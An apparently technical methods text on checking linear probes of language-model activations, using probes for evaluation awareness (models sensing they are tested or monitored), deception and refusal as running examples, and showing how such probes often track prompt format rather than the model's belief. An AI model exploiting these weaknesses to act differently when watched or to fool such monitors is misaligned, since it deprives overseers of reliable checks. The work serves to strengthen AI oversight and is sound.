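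A small margin doesn't prove that the probe relies on surface features. Sycophantic responses probably contain different words from frank ones, so a probe that tracks sycophancy and a classifier that counts words would agree on most of them. To tell the two apart, a team needs inputs whose wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a user's query requires, using 220 queries with misleading surface cues. The probes were right on 79% of them, while classifiers based on short word sequences or sentence embeddings were right on about 62%. This is much better evidence against reliance on surface features than a similar margin on ordinary queries would be, although it covers only the cues in those 220 queries.

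A team can also remove a cue by matching the two groups on it. The benchmark prompts in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the chat messages. The study divided the benchmark lengths into 30 bins and sampled the same number of chat messages from each bin, which left length almost useless as a cue. Probes still separated the matched groups almost perfectly, because the groups also differed in layout, which the study had not matched.

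### Control tasks and the guaranteed perfect fit

Even with good test data, a flexible probe may learn a labeling that the model doesn't represent. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label from the same 45 parts of speech and kept it wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

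| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorization. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

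*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes the design of the control task, which always gives a word the same label, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The paper objects that this makes the control unlike natural language and fairly trivial, since it is best solved by pure memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations. Memorizing arbitrary labels takes many bits, so this measure penalizes memorization without a search for selective probe settings.

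Memorization is certain to succeed on the training data when a linear probe has at least as many dimensions as examples. To fit n examples exactly, the weights w must satisfy n equations:

w · hᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n

If the activations are linearly independent, these equations have a solution for every possible set of labels y. For example, if two examples have activations (1, 2) and (3, 1), then w = (−0.2, 0.6) fits the labels 1 and 0 exactly, and w = (0.4, −0.2) fits them when they are swapped. With more dimensions than examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit, and identifying the right one requires knowledge beyond the data, as *Four lectures on probabilistic methods for data science* (2016) explains for such equations in general. One study of how models represent magnitude fits 26 number values in 4,096 dimensions, where the fit would be perfect for any 26 values.

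Only scores on held-out examples count, and those examples must not be near-copies of the training examples. Repeating the probing with shuffled labels, or with random numbers in place of the activations, takes little compute and will expose a leak. If either version does well on held-out data, something is wrong with the pipeline. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) run both checks in *Learning to Read Out*, and their accuracy with shuffled labels stayed below 0.56 on the main task sets.

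A good held-out score is consistent with two explanations that *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) distinguishes. The variable may lie along one of the main axes on which the activations vary, or the activations may contain so many features that the variable can be read linearly even though it accounts for only a tiny share of their variance.

### Shuffling the labels of a direction that is not trained on the test set

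Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorize from labels like those it is scored on. A difference of means built from one set of prompts and applied to another can't memorize the test labels, because it has no weights fitted to them. But the same prompts, model and layer search might still produce a high score however the contrast set was labeled. Noël therefore adapts the control by keeping all three the same and permuting only the labels in the contrast set.

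The details depend on how the direction was built. Manek used about 200 questions about testing and deployment, each with two versions that end in different answer letters. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of question i, the direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. The control flips the sign of each difference at random:

v = (s₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + sₙ(aₙ − bₙ)) / n, where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

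Shuffling activations across questions instead would break up the pairs, and the result would be the floor of a different procedure. The full control runs as follows:

1. Draw random signs and compute the resulting direction at every layer.
2. Score it on the test set by exactly the published rule, including the choice of the best layer.
3. Repeat many times (Noël used 200 draws), and record the mean and standard deviation of the scores.
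4. Report how many of these standard deviations the real score lies above the mean.

The mean of the shuffled-label scores is the floor, and their standard deviation matters as much. A score 0.05 above the floor is convincing if the standard deviation is 0.01 but unremarkable if it is 0.05.

Sometimes it is better to shuffle labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284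 in one model and 0.263 in the other. A team worried about topic, source or length can likewise shuffle labels only among inputs that match on that property.

### Why an arbitrary direction separates two classes

Random directions score 0.5 on average, but a short derivation shows why individual ones can score well above or below that.

Let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two test classes. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within a class, and tr(Σ) the sum of the variances of all D entries. Now draw a direction u of length 1 at random. The squares of its D entries add up to 1 and no entry is special, so each square is 1/D on average. The gap between the classes along u is δ · u, and its expected square is

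E[(δ · u)²] = |δ|² / D

The variance of the readings within a class, σᵤ², has the expected value

E[σᵤ²] = tr(Σ) / D

Let d′ be the gap divided by the standard deviation σᵤ. Dividing the first result by the second gives

E[d′²] ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ)

The number of dimensions has dropped out. If the readings in both classes follow normal distributions with the same variance, the difference between a random positive reading and a random negative one has mean d′ and variance 2, in units of σᵤ. The chance that this difference is above zero is

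AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose that activations have 4,096 independent entries, each with a variance of 1, so tr(Σ) = 4,096. The result depends on how the difference between the classes is spread over the entries:

| Difference between the classes | Squared length of δ | Typical d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a single entry | 4 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 in every entry | 256 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

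When a concept is confined to one entry, random directions score near chance. But classes that differ in format, vocabulary and source are likely to differ slightly in almost every entry, so nearly any direction will capture some of the difference. About half of the random directions have the opposite sign and score 0.43 instead of 0.57, but a rule that ignores the sign treats these scores as equal.

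Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which can have the same effect. *Four lectures* defines the stable rank as r = tr(Σ) / ‖Σ‖, where ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance along any direction. If the classes differ by one standard deviation along that direction, then |δ|² = ‖Σ‖ and the expected d′² is 1/r. A stable rank of 16 would again give an AUROC of 0.57, even in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

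The search for the best layer raises the floor further. In the example with a difference of 0.25 in every entry, d′ varies from one random direction to the next with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the layers amount to k independent tries and the sign doesn't matter, the median best score is as follows:

| Independent tries | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 45 | 0.67 |

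More test prompts would not lower this floor, because the random directions really do separate the two classes. They would reduce the inflation from layer selection in the previous section, which came from sampling error.

In Noël's data, |δ|² / tr(Σ) was two to three orders of magnitude larger than it would be if the separation lay along one direction. The formula predicted an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the observed value was 0.599. Noël offers this only as an order-of-magnitude account. The ratio differed by a factor of 8.2 across models, but the observed AUROC stayed between 0.593 and 0.605. One likely reason is that the formula assumes multiple-choice questions and free-form requests have the same covariance, and they don't.

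In another random control, Heidari and colleagues report that random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer of all six models. That average would be near 0.5 however well the individual directions separated the classes, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely draws and their AUROCs add up to 1. The useful information is in the spread, which they describe as tight. This suggests that the floor was lower for their last-token readings and test prompts than for Noël's. But their plot treats each layer separately, so it doesn't show what a random direction scores at its best layer.

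In another experiment, Heidari and colleagues did compare the real direction's peak correlation across layers with the peak for random directions. They correlated each prompt's reading with how openly the model's response mentioned being tested. The strongest correlation in any model was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B, where random directions peaked at 0.134. In four of the six models, the real direction's peak was below the random one. Without the control, these correlations could have been mistaken for a weak but real relationship.

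### Published scores and their floors

Noël applied the sign-flip control to the directions Manek had released for four Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The released notebook formats the prompts in two ways and doesn't indicate which one produced the published scores. Noël ran the control with both, making eight comparisons. The scores of the content-free directions were between 70% and 116% as far from 0.5 as the published scores.

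For the smallest model, the published AUROC of 0.711 was 2.07 standard deviations above the floor with one rendering (0.648) but only 0.18 above it with the other (0.706). For the largest, the published 0.690 was below both floors (0.720 and 0.703). With a threshold of two standard deviations above the floor, one model passed with the system rendering and two different models passed with the user rendering, so none passed with both. Anyone using these scores to decide which models are aware of tests would get a different list depending on an unrecorded formatting choice.

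The problem extends beyond evaluation awareness. Noël repeated the comparison with refusal directions, using a test set of harmful and harmless instructions that a bag-of-words classifier also separated at 0.993. Three of the 11 combinations of model and concept exceeded their floor by two standard deviations.

The result also depends on the type of control. For Noël's own evaluation-awareness directions, the score was below the shuffled-label floor in 3 of 7 models, but below a random-vector floor in 6 of 7. The random vectors were as similar between adjacent layers as the real directions, but their similarity fell faster as the layers got further apart, so the search over layers had more independent tries. Noël treats the shuffled-label floor as the main one, partly because a higher floor makes it easier to conclude that a score has failed.

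Noël limits the conclusion to the estimator, the procedure that turns prompts and activations into a score, and makes no claim about whether models represent the fact that they are being tested. A model could represent this along a different direction, or along the same direction in a way that the test set can't reveal because format differences dominate. A score at the floor is therefore not evidence for or against such a representation.

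### An untrained copy of the model

The remaining control repeats the whole analysis on a network with the same architecture and random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment, in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon found regions that predicted social emotions. The paper proposes a formal test. Randomize the weights B times, run the same method on each copy and compute

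p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. If the direction is a difference of means, the team has to recompute it in each copy, because the trained model's direction would be arbitrary there.

In BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better than those on the randomized copies only in the middle layers. A random network still gives different words different vectors and passes a scrambled mixture of them to later layers, so a probe on its activations works much like a text-only classifier. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found the same in newer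 models, where its method for finding features scored 0.60 to 0.68 on untrained copies of three models and 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained versions.

A team can also randomize only part of the network. *Dead Salmons* predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, keeping the trained input embeddings and randomizing the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. Most of the geographic information the probe used was therefore already in the input embeddings. Randomizing the whole network would have hidden this by destroying the embeddings too.

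If the probe scores the same on the trained model and the untrained copy, it could have obtained the information from the input without using anything the model learned. The trained model may still contain that information.

### An audit of a perfect score

*Probing is not enough; a validity audit for any probe*, a forum post, audits its author's own probe, which was meant to measure whether a model believes it is being monitored. The probe had an AUROC of 1.00. The prompts signaled monitoring with a tag that identified the user as free-tier. Deleting the tag lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while deleting a random passage of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. Steering with the probe's direction changed the model's behavior no more than steering with random directions, but the author calls this result inconclusive because the behavior was so rare.

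The deletion test alone can't establish the author's conclusion that the probe detected the tag and not the model's belief. If the tag is the model's only evidence of whether it is monitored, a perfect measure of its belief would also drop to 0.50 without the tag. Expressing the same condition in different words would distinguish the two explanations. The audit does show that a probe that detects a single string could have produced the AUROC of 1.00.

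The post also reports a refusal direction that passed. It scored 0.97 on harmful and harmless prompts that shared trigger words, while the text baseline scored 0.59. The 0.97 is slightly inflated because the author chose the best of five layers on the same data. On Noël's refusal test set, whose prompts were not matched for wording, text alone scored 0.993. Both sets test the same concept, so most of the difference between the text scores comes from how the prompts were written. A team can lower the text baseline by writing matched pairs before it scores any direction.

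## Checking that new data and other fitting methods give the same direction

Many different directions can separate the same two classes, and the contrast data and fitting method determine which one a team ends up with. If a second sample of contrast prompts, or a second standard method, gives a direction that ranks new inputs differently, the readings depend partly on choices that have nothing to do with the model. The check for this is cheap:

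1. Split the contrast set at random into two halves. Keep both members of a pair in the same half, along with any prompts that share a template or source text.
2. Compute a direction from each half at the layer and token position already fixed, and record the cosine similarity between the two.
3. Repeat over 20 or more random splits and report the spread.
4. Shuffle the labels within each half and repeat, to find the cosine that the procedure gives without the concept.
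5. Run a second fitting method on the same halves.
6. Project one common set of inputs onto every direction, and correlate the readings separately within each class. The gap between the classes would otherwise make any two working directions look similar.

The random seed affects a difference-of-means direction only by changing how the data is split, because the direction is calculated from a formula. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights also has a single best solution. Probes that start from random weights and have no single best solution can give different directions on the same data, so they need to be trained with several seeds on each half.

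### What cosine to expect by chance

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.044 for 512 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. This follows from rotating the axes so that the first direction lies along axis one. The cosine is then the first entry of the second direction's unit vector, and the square of that entry averages 1/d.

This is too low a floor for directions made from activations. A difference of means with shuffled labels lies mostly where the activations vary most, and so does the next one. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the typical cosine between two such directions is about

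√tr(Σ²) / tr(Σ)

The cosine between two unrelated probe directions has a typical size of 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in the activation, if the activations vary equally in every direction. If 25 dimensions share nearly all the variance equally, the typical size is 0.2, however large d is. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) repeats a related warning that uneven variation inflates cosines in late layers. Refitting the probes on shuffled labels measures this chance level directly.

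A cosine far above chance may still be too low for measurement. When activations vary equally in every direction, the correlation between the readings on two directions equals their cosine. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.45 is 29 standard deviations above the average for random directions, which is zero, so the two directions are clearly related. But their readings share only 0.45², or 20%, of their variance. An input with one of the highest readings on one direction could easily have an average reading on the other.

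### How many examples a stable direction takes

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured this for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as comforting and tormenting. They had language models write matched stories, 1,000 for each side of a pair, and computed each pair's difference of means in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the range of the three models' medians.

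| Stories per class | AUROC on held-out stories | Cosine between independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 (halves of the full set) | not compared | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories per class, then, a direction can already be a decent classifier while another eight stories would give a very different one. A simple model explains both columns. Let S be the squared length of the true difference between the classes, and N the squared length of the sampling noise with one example per class. With n examples the noise falls to N/n. In a space with many dimensions, the noise in one sample is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the other and to the true difference, so

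cos ≈ S / (S + N/n)

The cosines at n = 8 imply that N is about 9 to 12.5 times S. The formula then predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 at n = 128, matching what Scherbakov and colleagues observed. A team can also use the formula to plan data collection, because a cosine of c between two halves of a dataset implies a cosine of about 2c / (1 + c) between two samples that are each as large as the full dataset.

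If c is the cosine between two independent directions, each has a cosine of about √c with the direction that unlimited data would give. With eight stories, c is roughly 0.43, so that cosine is about 0.66. Suppose the ideal direction separates the classes by three standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.98. If variance is equal in every direction, a direction with a cosine of 0.66 to the ideal one still separates the classes by two standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.92. A direction with a large error can therefore still classify well, because the error removes only part of the separation between the classes.

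Matching stories in pairs also reduces noise. The comparison of halves kept each story in the same half as its opposite, written from the same setup, while the comparisons at sample sizes of 8 and 128 sampled the two classes separately. The formula predicts about 0.98 for unmatched samples of 500. The observed 0.994 to 0.995 implies about a quarter as much noise, probably because differences in plot and characters cancel within a pair.

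Teams with little data often use the bootstrap instead of disjoint halves. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses 32 training pairs per moral concept in 2,048 dimensions. It draws 32 pairs with replacement 200 times, retrains the probe each time and calls a direction stable if its average cosine with the full-data direction is above 0.8. Each resample reuses about 63% of the original pairs, so the directions share much of their noise. For a difference of means, even pure noise would give a bootstrap cosine of about 0.71, and a bootstrap cosine of 0.8 would correspond to only about 0.44 between directions from independent samples. The exact figures would differ for the paper's trained probes, but interpreting the 0.8 threshold still requires a baseline from the same procedure with shuffled labels.

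Some concepts also need more examples than others. The contrasts between truthfulness and lying, loyalty and betrayal, egoism and altruism, and aligned and misgeneralized goals were among the slowest 5% to converge in all three models. Contrasts converged more slowly when their two sides used similar words. Very stable directions therefore call for caution, because a difference in vocabulary can also produce a stable direction. Split halves of a contrast set share the same confounds, and adding data makes the direction converge on those too.

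Splitting the data by source instead of at random can reveal when a direction partly reflects the source. In one set of stories, two language models had each written half. Directions from random halves agreed at 0.994 to 0.995, but directions from the two writers' halves agreed at only 0.87, with the same number of stories. The difference can't be sampling noise, so part of each direction reflects who wrote the stories. AUROC barely detected this, since directions from one writer's stories classified the other's with an AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998. Changing the stories' language or genre, or the prompt format around them, moved the directions less.

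### Accurate probes whose directions do not recur

Trained probes can be much less stable than differences of means. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states of 512 dimensions each. They trained linear probes to predict properties of individual maze cells from these states, using five random seeds, and compared the weight vectors. These are results for one of the two states at the final step:

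| Property of the cell | Accuracy | Cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Is a wall | 100.0% | 0.79 |
| Lies on the best path | 98.6% | 0.77 |
| Is passable but off the path | 98.5% | 0.47 |
| Is a corner on the path | 81.0% | 0.19 |
| Is a junction | 77.8% | 0.07 |
| Is near the goal | 84.9% | 0.06 |
| Is near the start | 83.0% | 0.06 |
| Is a dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 |

Random directions had an average absolute cosine of 0.035, so a researcher could not use the dead-end direction from one seed to predict the direction from the next. The dead-end probes' accuracy is harder to interpret because dead ends may be rare enough that always guessing "no" would score well. Probes for the same property reached 96.6% in the paper's main experiments, so these refits were also well below the accuracy that the activations allow. An accuracy above 80% therefore did not guarantee that a probe had found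 a stable direction for dead ends, though the network may still have one. In the network's other state, the junction probes were 86.1% accurate and their directions agreed across seeds with a cosine of 0.70.

The same paper's Sudoku results show how instability can distort comparisons between concepts. Probes for repeated digits in a row, a column and a box, all trained on the same data, had cosines of about 0.95 with one another. Probes for the same property had cosines of only about 0.71 across seeds, where the training data differed. The probes for different properties were probably more alike because training on the same cells made them pick up the same noise.

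To avoid this, a team should compute each concept's direction on a different half. It can then correct for the noise with a formula that psychologists have long used for unreliable tests:

corrected cosine ≈ c₁₂ / √(c₁ · c₂)

Here c₁₂ is the cosine between the two concepts' directions from opposite halves, and c₁ and c₂ are each concept's own split-half cosine. The formula also roughly applies when comparing two fitting methods. If each method has a split-half cosine of 0.5 and the cosine between the two methods' directions is 0.45, the corrected value is 0.9, and more data should bring the directions together. If the split-half cosines are 0.95 instead, the corrected value is 0.47, and the methods are converging on different directions.

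### Why a difference of means and a probe disagree

The difference of means converges on δ, the difference between the two classes' average activations. A probe that minimizes classification errors also takes account of how activations vary within a class. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹δ

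Logistic regression approaches this direction with enough data and no regularization penalty. The two directions are the same when activations vary equally in every direction, but otherwise they usually differ.

A case with two coordinates shows how. Let the classes differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, so δ = (1, 0). Within each class, let both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9:

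Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

Inverting the matrix gives

Σ⁻¹ = (1 / 0.19) · [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]]

so w = (5.26, −4.74), which points the same way as (1, −0.9). The probe puts a large negative weight on a coordinate that has no class difference at all. It does this because the second coordinate is a good record of the noise in the first, and subtracting it removes most of that noise.

Along δ, the gap between the classes is 1 and the standard deviation is 1, so the formula used earlier for random directions gives an AUROC of Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. Along (1, −0.9) the gap is still 1, but the variance is 1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.81 = 0.19. The gap is therefore 2.29 standard deviations and the AUROC is 0.95.

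The cosine between the two directions is 0.74, but the correlation between their readings within a class is only 0.44. The two directions can also rank inputs in opposite orders. For example, the activation (2, 2) has a higher reading than (1, 0) on the difference of means (2 against 1) but a lower one on the probe (0.15 against 0.74). *Don't Ask* corrected for oversized entries by dividing each entry by its own variance, but that would change nothing here because the variances are equal.

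The probe's advantage depends on the correlation staying the same. If the new data have the same class difference but a different correlation, the AUROCs are as follows:

| Correlation in the new data | Difference of means | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| −0.9 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The difference of means is sometimes less safe than the probe. If new inputs raise both coordinates by 1 for some unrelated reason, the difference-of-means reading rises by the full gap between its readings for the two classes, while the probe's reading rises by only a tenth of the corresponding gap.

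A penalty on large weights moves the probe toward the difference of means. One common version replaces Σ with Σ + λI, which adds λ to every variance. In the example, the ratio of the second weight to the first is −0.9 with no penalty, −0.45 with λ = 1 and −0.08 with λ = 10. Logistic regression therefore gives different directions depending on the strength of the penalty, which a paper should report.

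### Reading weights as a pattern

Brain researchers met this problem earlier, when they treated large classifier weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why this fails. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. A filter must also cancel noise, so it can have large weights where the signal is absent. For a single signal, they convert one into the other with

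a ∝ Σₓ w

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes together. Each entry of a is proportional to the covariance between one coordinate and the reading. In the example above, multiplying (1, −0.9) by Σₓ gives a vector proportional to (1, 0), so the misleading second weight disappears.

In 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, patterns computed this way correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99. The raw weights of the three classifiers correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 to 0.76, and they varied much more between datasets, partly because the simulated noise differed each time. Haufe and colleagues add that penalizing the weights does not make them interpretable, and that a pattern is only as good as the signal the filter extracts.

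In a language model, the vector that best describes how the classes differ may not be the best one to project onto. To find out whether two probes respond to the same class difference, a team should compare their patterns as well as their weights. Similar patterns with different weights suggest that the probes extract the same signal but cancel noise differently. Their readings still aren't interchangeable, because each reading includes the noise that its probe fails to cancel.

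### Three methods applied to conflicting instructions

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave models a system instruction and a user instruction that contradict each other, such as to answer in JSON or in plain prose. They then predicted from the last prompt token which one the model would follow, using a difference of means, Σ⁻¹δ with very little regularization, and logistic regression. The table gives each method's best balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two outcomes. The last column is a classifier that knew only which instructions were in conflict, which of them was the system's, and how the prompt phrased them. (For the other two models, the best Σ⁻¹δ result came from a token in the model's response.)

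| Model | Difference of means | Σ⁻¹δ | Logistic regression | Prompt details only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the average absolute cosine across layers was 0.022 between the difference of means and Σ⁻¹δ, 0.069 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between Σ⁻¹δ and logistic regression. The three pairs ranked in the same order in the other two models.

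A cosine of 0.022 is close to the 0.016 typical of random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions, but neither direction is necessarily noise. The exact cosine between δ and Σ⁻¹δ is always positive and can be as low as 2√κ / (1 + κ), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance along any direction. If κ is 10,000, that minimum is 0.02. Noise in estimating Σ⁻¹ could also produce a cosine this low, and split-half cosines for each method would distinguish the two explanations.

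The accuracies don't support Balp-Straffon and colleagues' description of the three probes as equivalent for classification. The difference of means is at most about a point more accurate than the prompt details alone, while the other two methods beat that baseline by 9 to 20 points. The difference of means may therefore mostly reflect which instructions are in conflict, while the other two may reflect something closer to the model's choice. Scoring each direction separately within each pair of instructions would test this.

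Two fitting methods can score equally on held-out examples and still perform differently on new data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, deception directions from a difference of means and from logistic regression both had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples when the readings were averaged over tokens. On the two new datasets, the difference of means did best on one and logistic regression did best on the other. With last-token readings, logistic regression scored higher than the difference of means on the held-out examples (0.996 against 0.948) but lower on the two new datasets combined (0.571 against 0.696).

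### When a disagreement matters

If a detector will run only on data like its test set, a disagreement between directions is harmless as long as the chosen direction scores well on that set.

When directions are used as measurements, agreement between their readings matters more than their cosine. Suppose two directions differ only in their weight on an entry that has the same value in every input. Their cosine could be 0.7 or lower, but apart from a change of scale, their readings would differ only by a constant, so every comparison between inputs would be the same. The difference would matter if a new kind of input changed that entry. The inputs used to compare the readings should therefore cover the whole intended range, including any conditions the team plans to compare.

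A disagreement between two fitting methods changes the measurement if it changes the order of the inputs or the size of the difference between conditions. More data will help if the split-half cosines are low. If each method is stable and they still disagree, averaging their directions produces a third that is no better justified. The team should report the main comparison under both methods and find out which property of the inputs changes one reading but not the other. If that property is irrelevant to the concept, the direction it doesn't affect is the better measure for those inputs.

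## Checking the direction across prompt wordings

Both halves of a split contrast set use the same wording, so agreement between their directions can't show whether a different wording would give the same direction. To test this, a team has to word the contrast in several ways and repeat the measurement with each.

### Crossing several framings of each class

The procedure holds the tasks fixed and changes only the text around them:

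1. Write several framings for each class, for example six that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use.
2. Put every framing around every task. Check that the task text is identical byte for byte, because a stray line ending can change how it splits into tokens.
3. Average the activations under each framing, at the layer and token position already fixed.
4. Subtract each ordinary-use average from each test average. Six framings of each kind give 36 directions.
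5. Score all 36 on the same test prompts and report every score.

This is a crossed design, which means that it includes every combination of the two sets of framings. The crossing itself is nearly free. If Eᵢ is the average activation under test framing i and Dⱼ the average under ordinary-use framing j, then

vᵢⱼ = Eᵢ − Dⱼ

so the model processes the tasks under 12 framings, and the 36 directions follow by subtraction. Matching each test framing with a single ordinary-use framing would give only six directions from the same activations, and nobody could tell which of the two framings had caused a difference between them.

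The hard part is deciding which wordings count as versions of the same contrast. Kishore (2026) discusses the same problem for language models that grade students' writing in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* A rewording that adds a grading criterion measures something different, so including it would exaggerate the effect of wording, while using near-identical paraphrases would hide that effect. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings that differ only in features irrelevant to the property being measured, and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent.

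Different framings of a test rarely meet that standard. A leaderboard and a safety exercise are both tests, but a model could represent them differently for good reason. A team can separate the effect of wording from the effect of scenario by writing several paraphrases of each of several scenarios. Disagreement between paraphrases of the same scenario then reflects wording, but scenarios may also disagree because the prompts describe different things.

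### Thirty-six directions for one concept

Noël ran the crossed experiment with six scenarios per class and one wording of each. The test framings describe a benchmark, a leaderboard, a certification, a grading rubric, a red-team exercise (a deliberate attempt to provoke bad behavior) and a monitored trial. The deployment framings describe an everyday chat, a production service, user support, a programming tool, a request for advice and an agent partway through a job. The deployment framings that Noël prints also mention grading or review, to say there is none, so such words alone don't separate the classes.

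Noël compared the directions in ten models from four families. Two directions built from the same pair of framings on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.375, an angle of about 68 degrees. The average over the prompt included the framing's own tokens, which might have exaggerated the difference, but reading only the last token gave similar values of 0.984 and 0.352.

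The split-half cosine of 0.9995 is easy to reach in this design because the same task text appears in both classes, so most of its contribution cancels. The direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction. In Manek's contrast set, the two versions of a question differ only in the answer letter, and what that letter means depends on the question. The direction from one question there had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction. A near-perfect split-half cosine may therefore mean only that the tasks contribute little to the direction.

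The 0.375 also needs unpacking, because some of the pairs it compares share a framing. Noël reports that 27.3% of the directions' variance is common to all pairs, 39.9% is specific to the test framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing. Adding up the parts that two directions have in common gives their expected cosine:

| What the two pairs share | Number of such pairs, out of 35 | Expected cosine |
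|---|---|---|
| The test framing | 5 | 0.67 |
| The deployment framing | 5 | 0.59 |
| Neither framing | 25 | 0.27 |

The weighted average is 0.375, which equals the observed value. But two independent teams would normally share neither framing, so 0.27 is the better estimate of how well their directions would agree.

For the scores, Noël used four Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the usual 400 testing and deployment prompts. The score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, as in earlier studies. These are the results for three pairs that share the monitored-trial framing:

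| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude that larger models are more aware of tests when using the first framing, but less aware when using the third, although the whole trend in the third row comes from the smallest model. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and 21 were positive and 15 negative.

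Chance alone could produce a range that wide across 36 pairs, because with only four models and normally distributed noise, every correlation between −1 and +1 is equally likely. Noël therefore split the test prompts into halves 20 times and computed each pair's slope on both. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which implies 0.874 for the full set of prompts, so the slopes are mostly repeatable across test prompts. This shows that each model responds to each framing in its own consistent way, and that the slope across the four models can be positive or negative. But both halves use the same four models, so the check doesn't show that a framing would give the same slope in four other models of these sizes.

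The models' ranking was about as unstable as the slopes. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all framings rank the models identically and near 0 when their rankings are unrelated, was 0.066. In simulated experiments of the same shape with real differences between models, the median W was 0.740. Averaged over the framings, the four models' scores spanned 0.023, compared with 0.102 in Manek's published results for the same models.

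### How many framings a comparison needs

Researchers can use generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for test scores, to plan the next experiment from results like these. The theory distinguishes the object of measurement, here the model, from facets, which are the other choices behind a score, here the framing and the sample of items. If a framing raises every model's score by the same amount, comparisons between models stay the same. If it affects models differently, which is called an interaction, the comparisons can change. Suppose model A scores 0.70 under one framing and 0.60 under another, while model B scores 0.60 and 0.70. Their averages are equal, but a researcher who uses only one framing will find a difference of 0.10 in favor of one model.

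The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in the models' relative scores that comes from stable differences between them:

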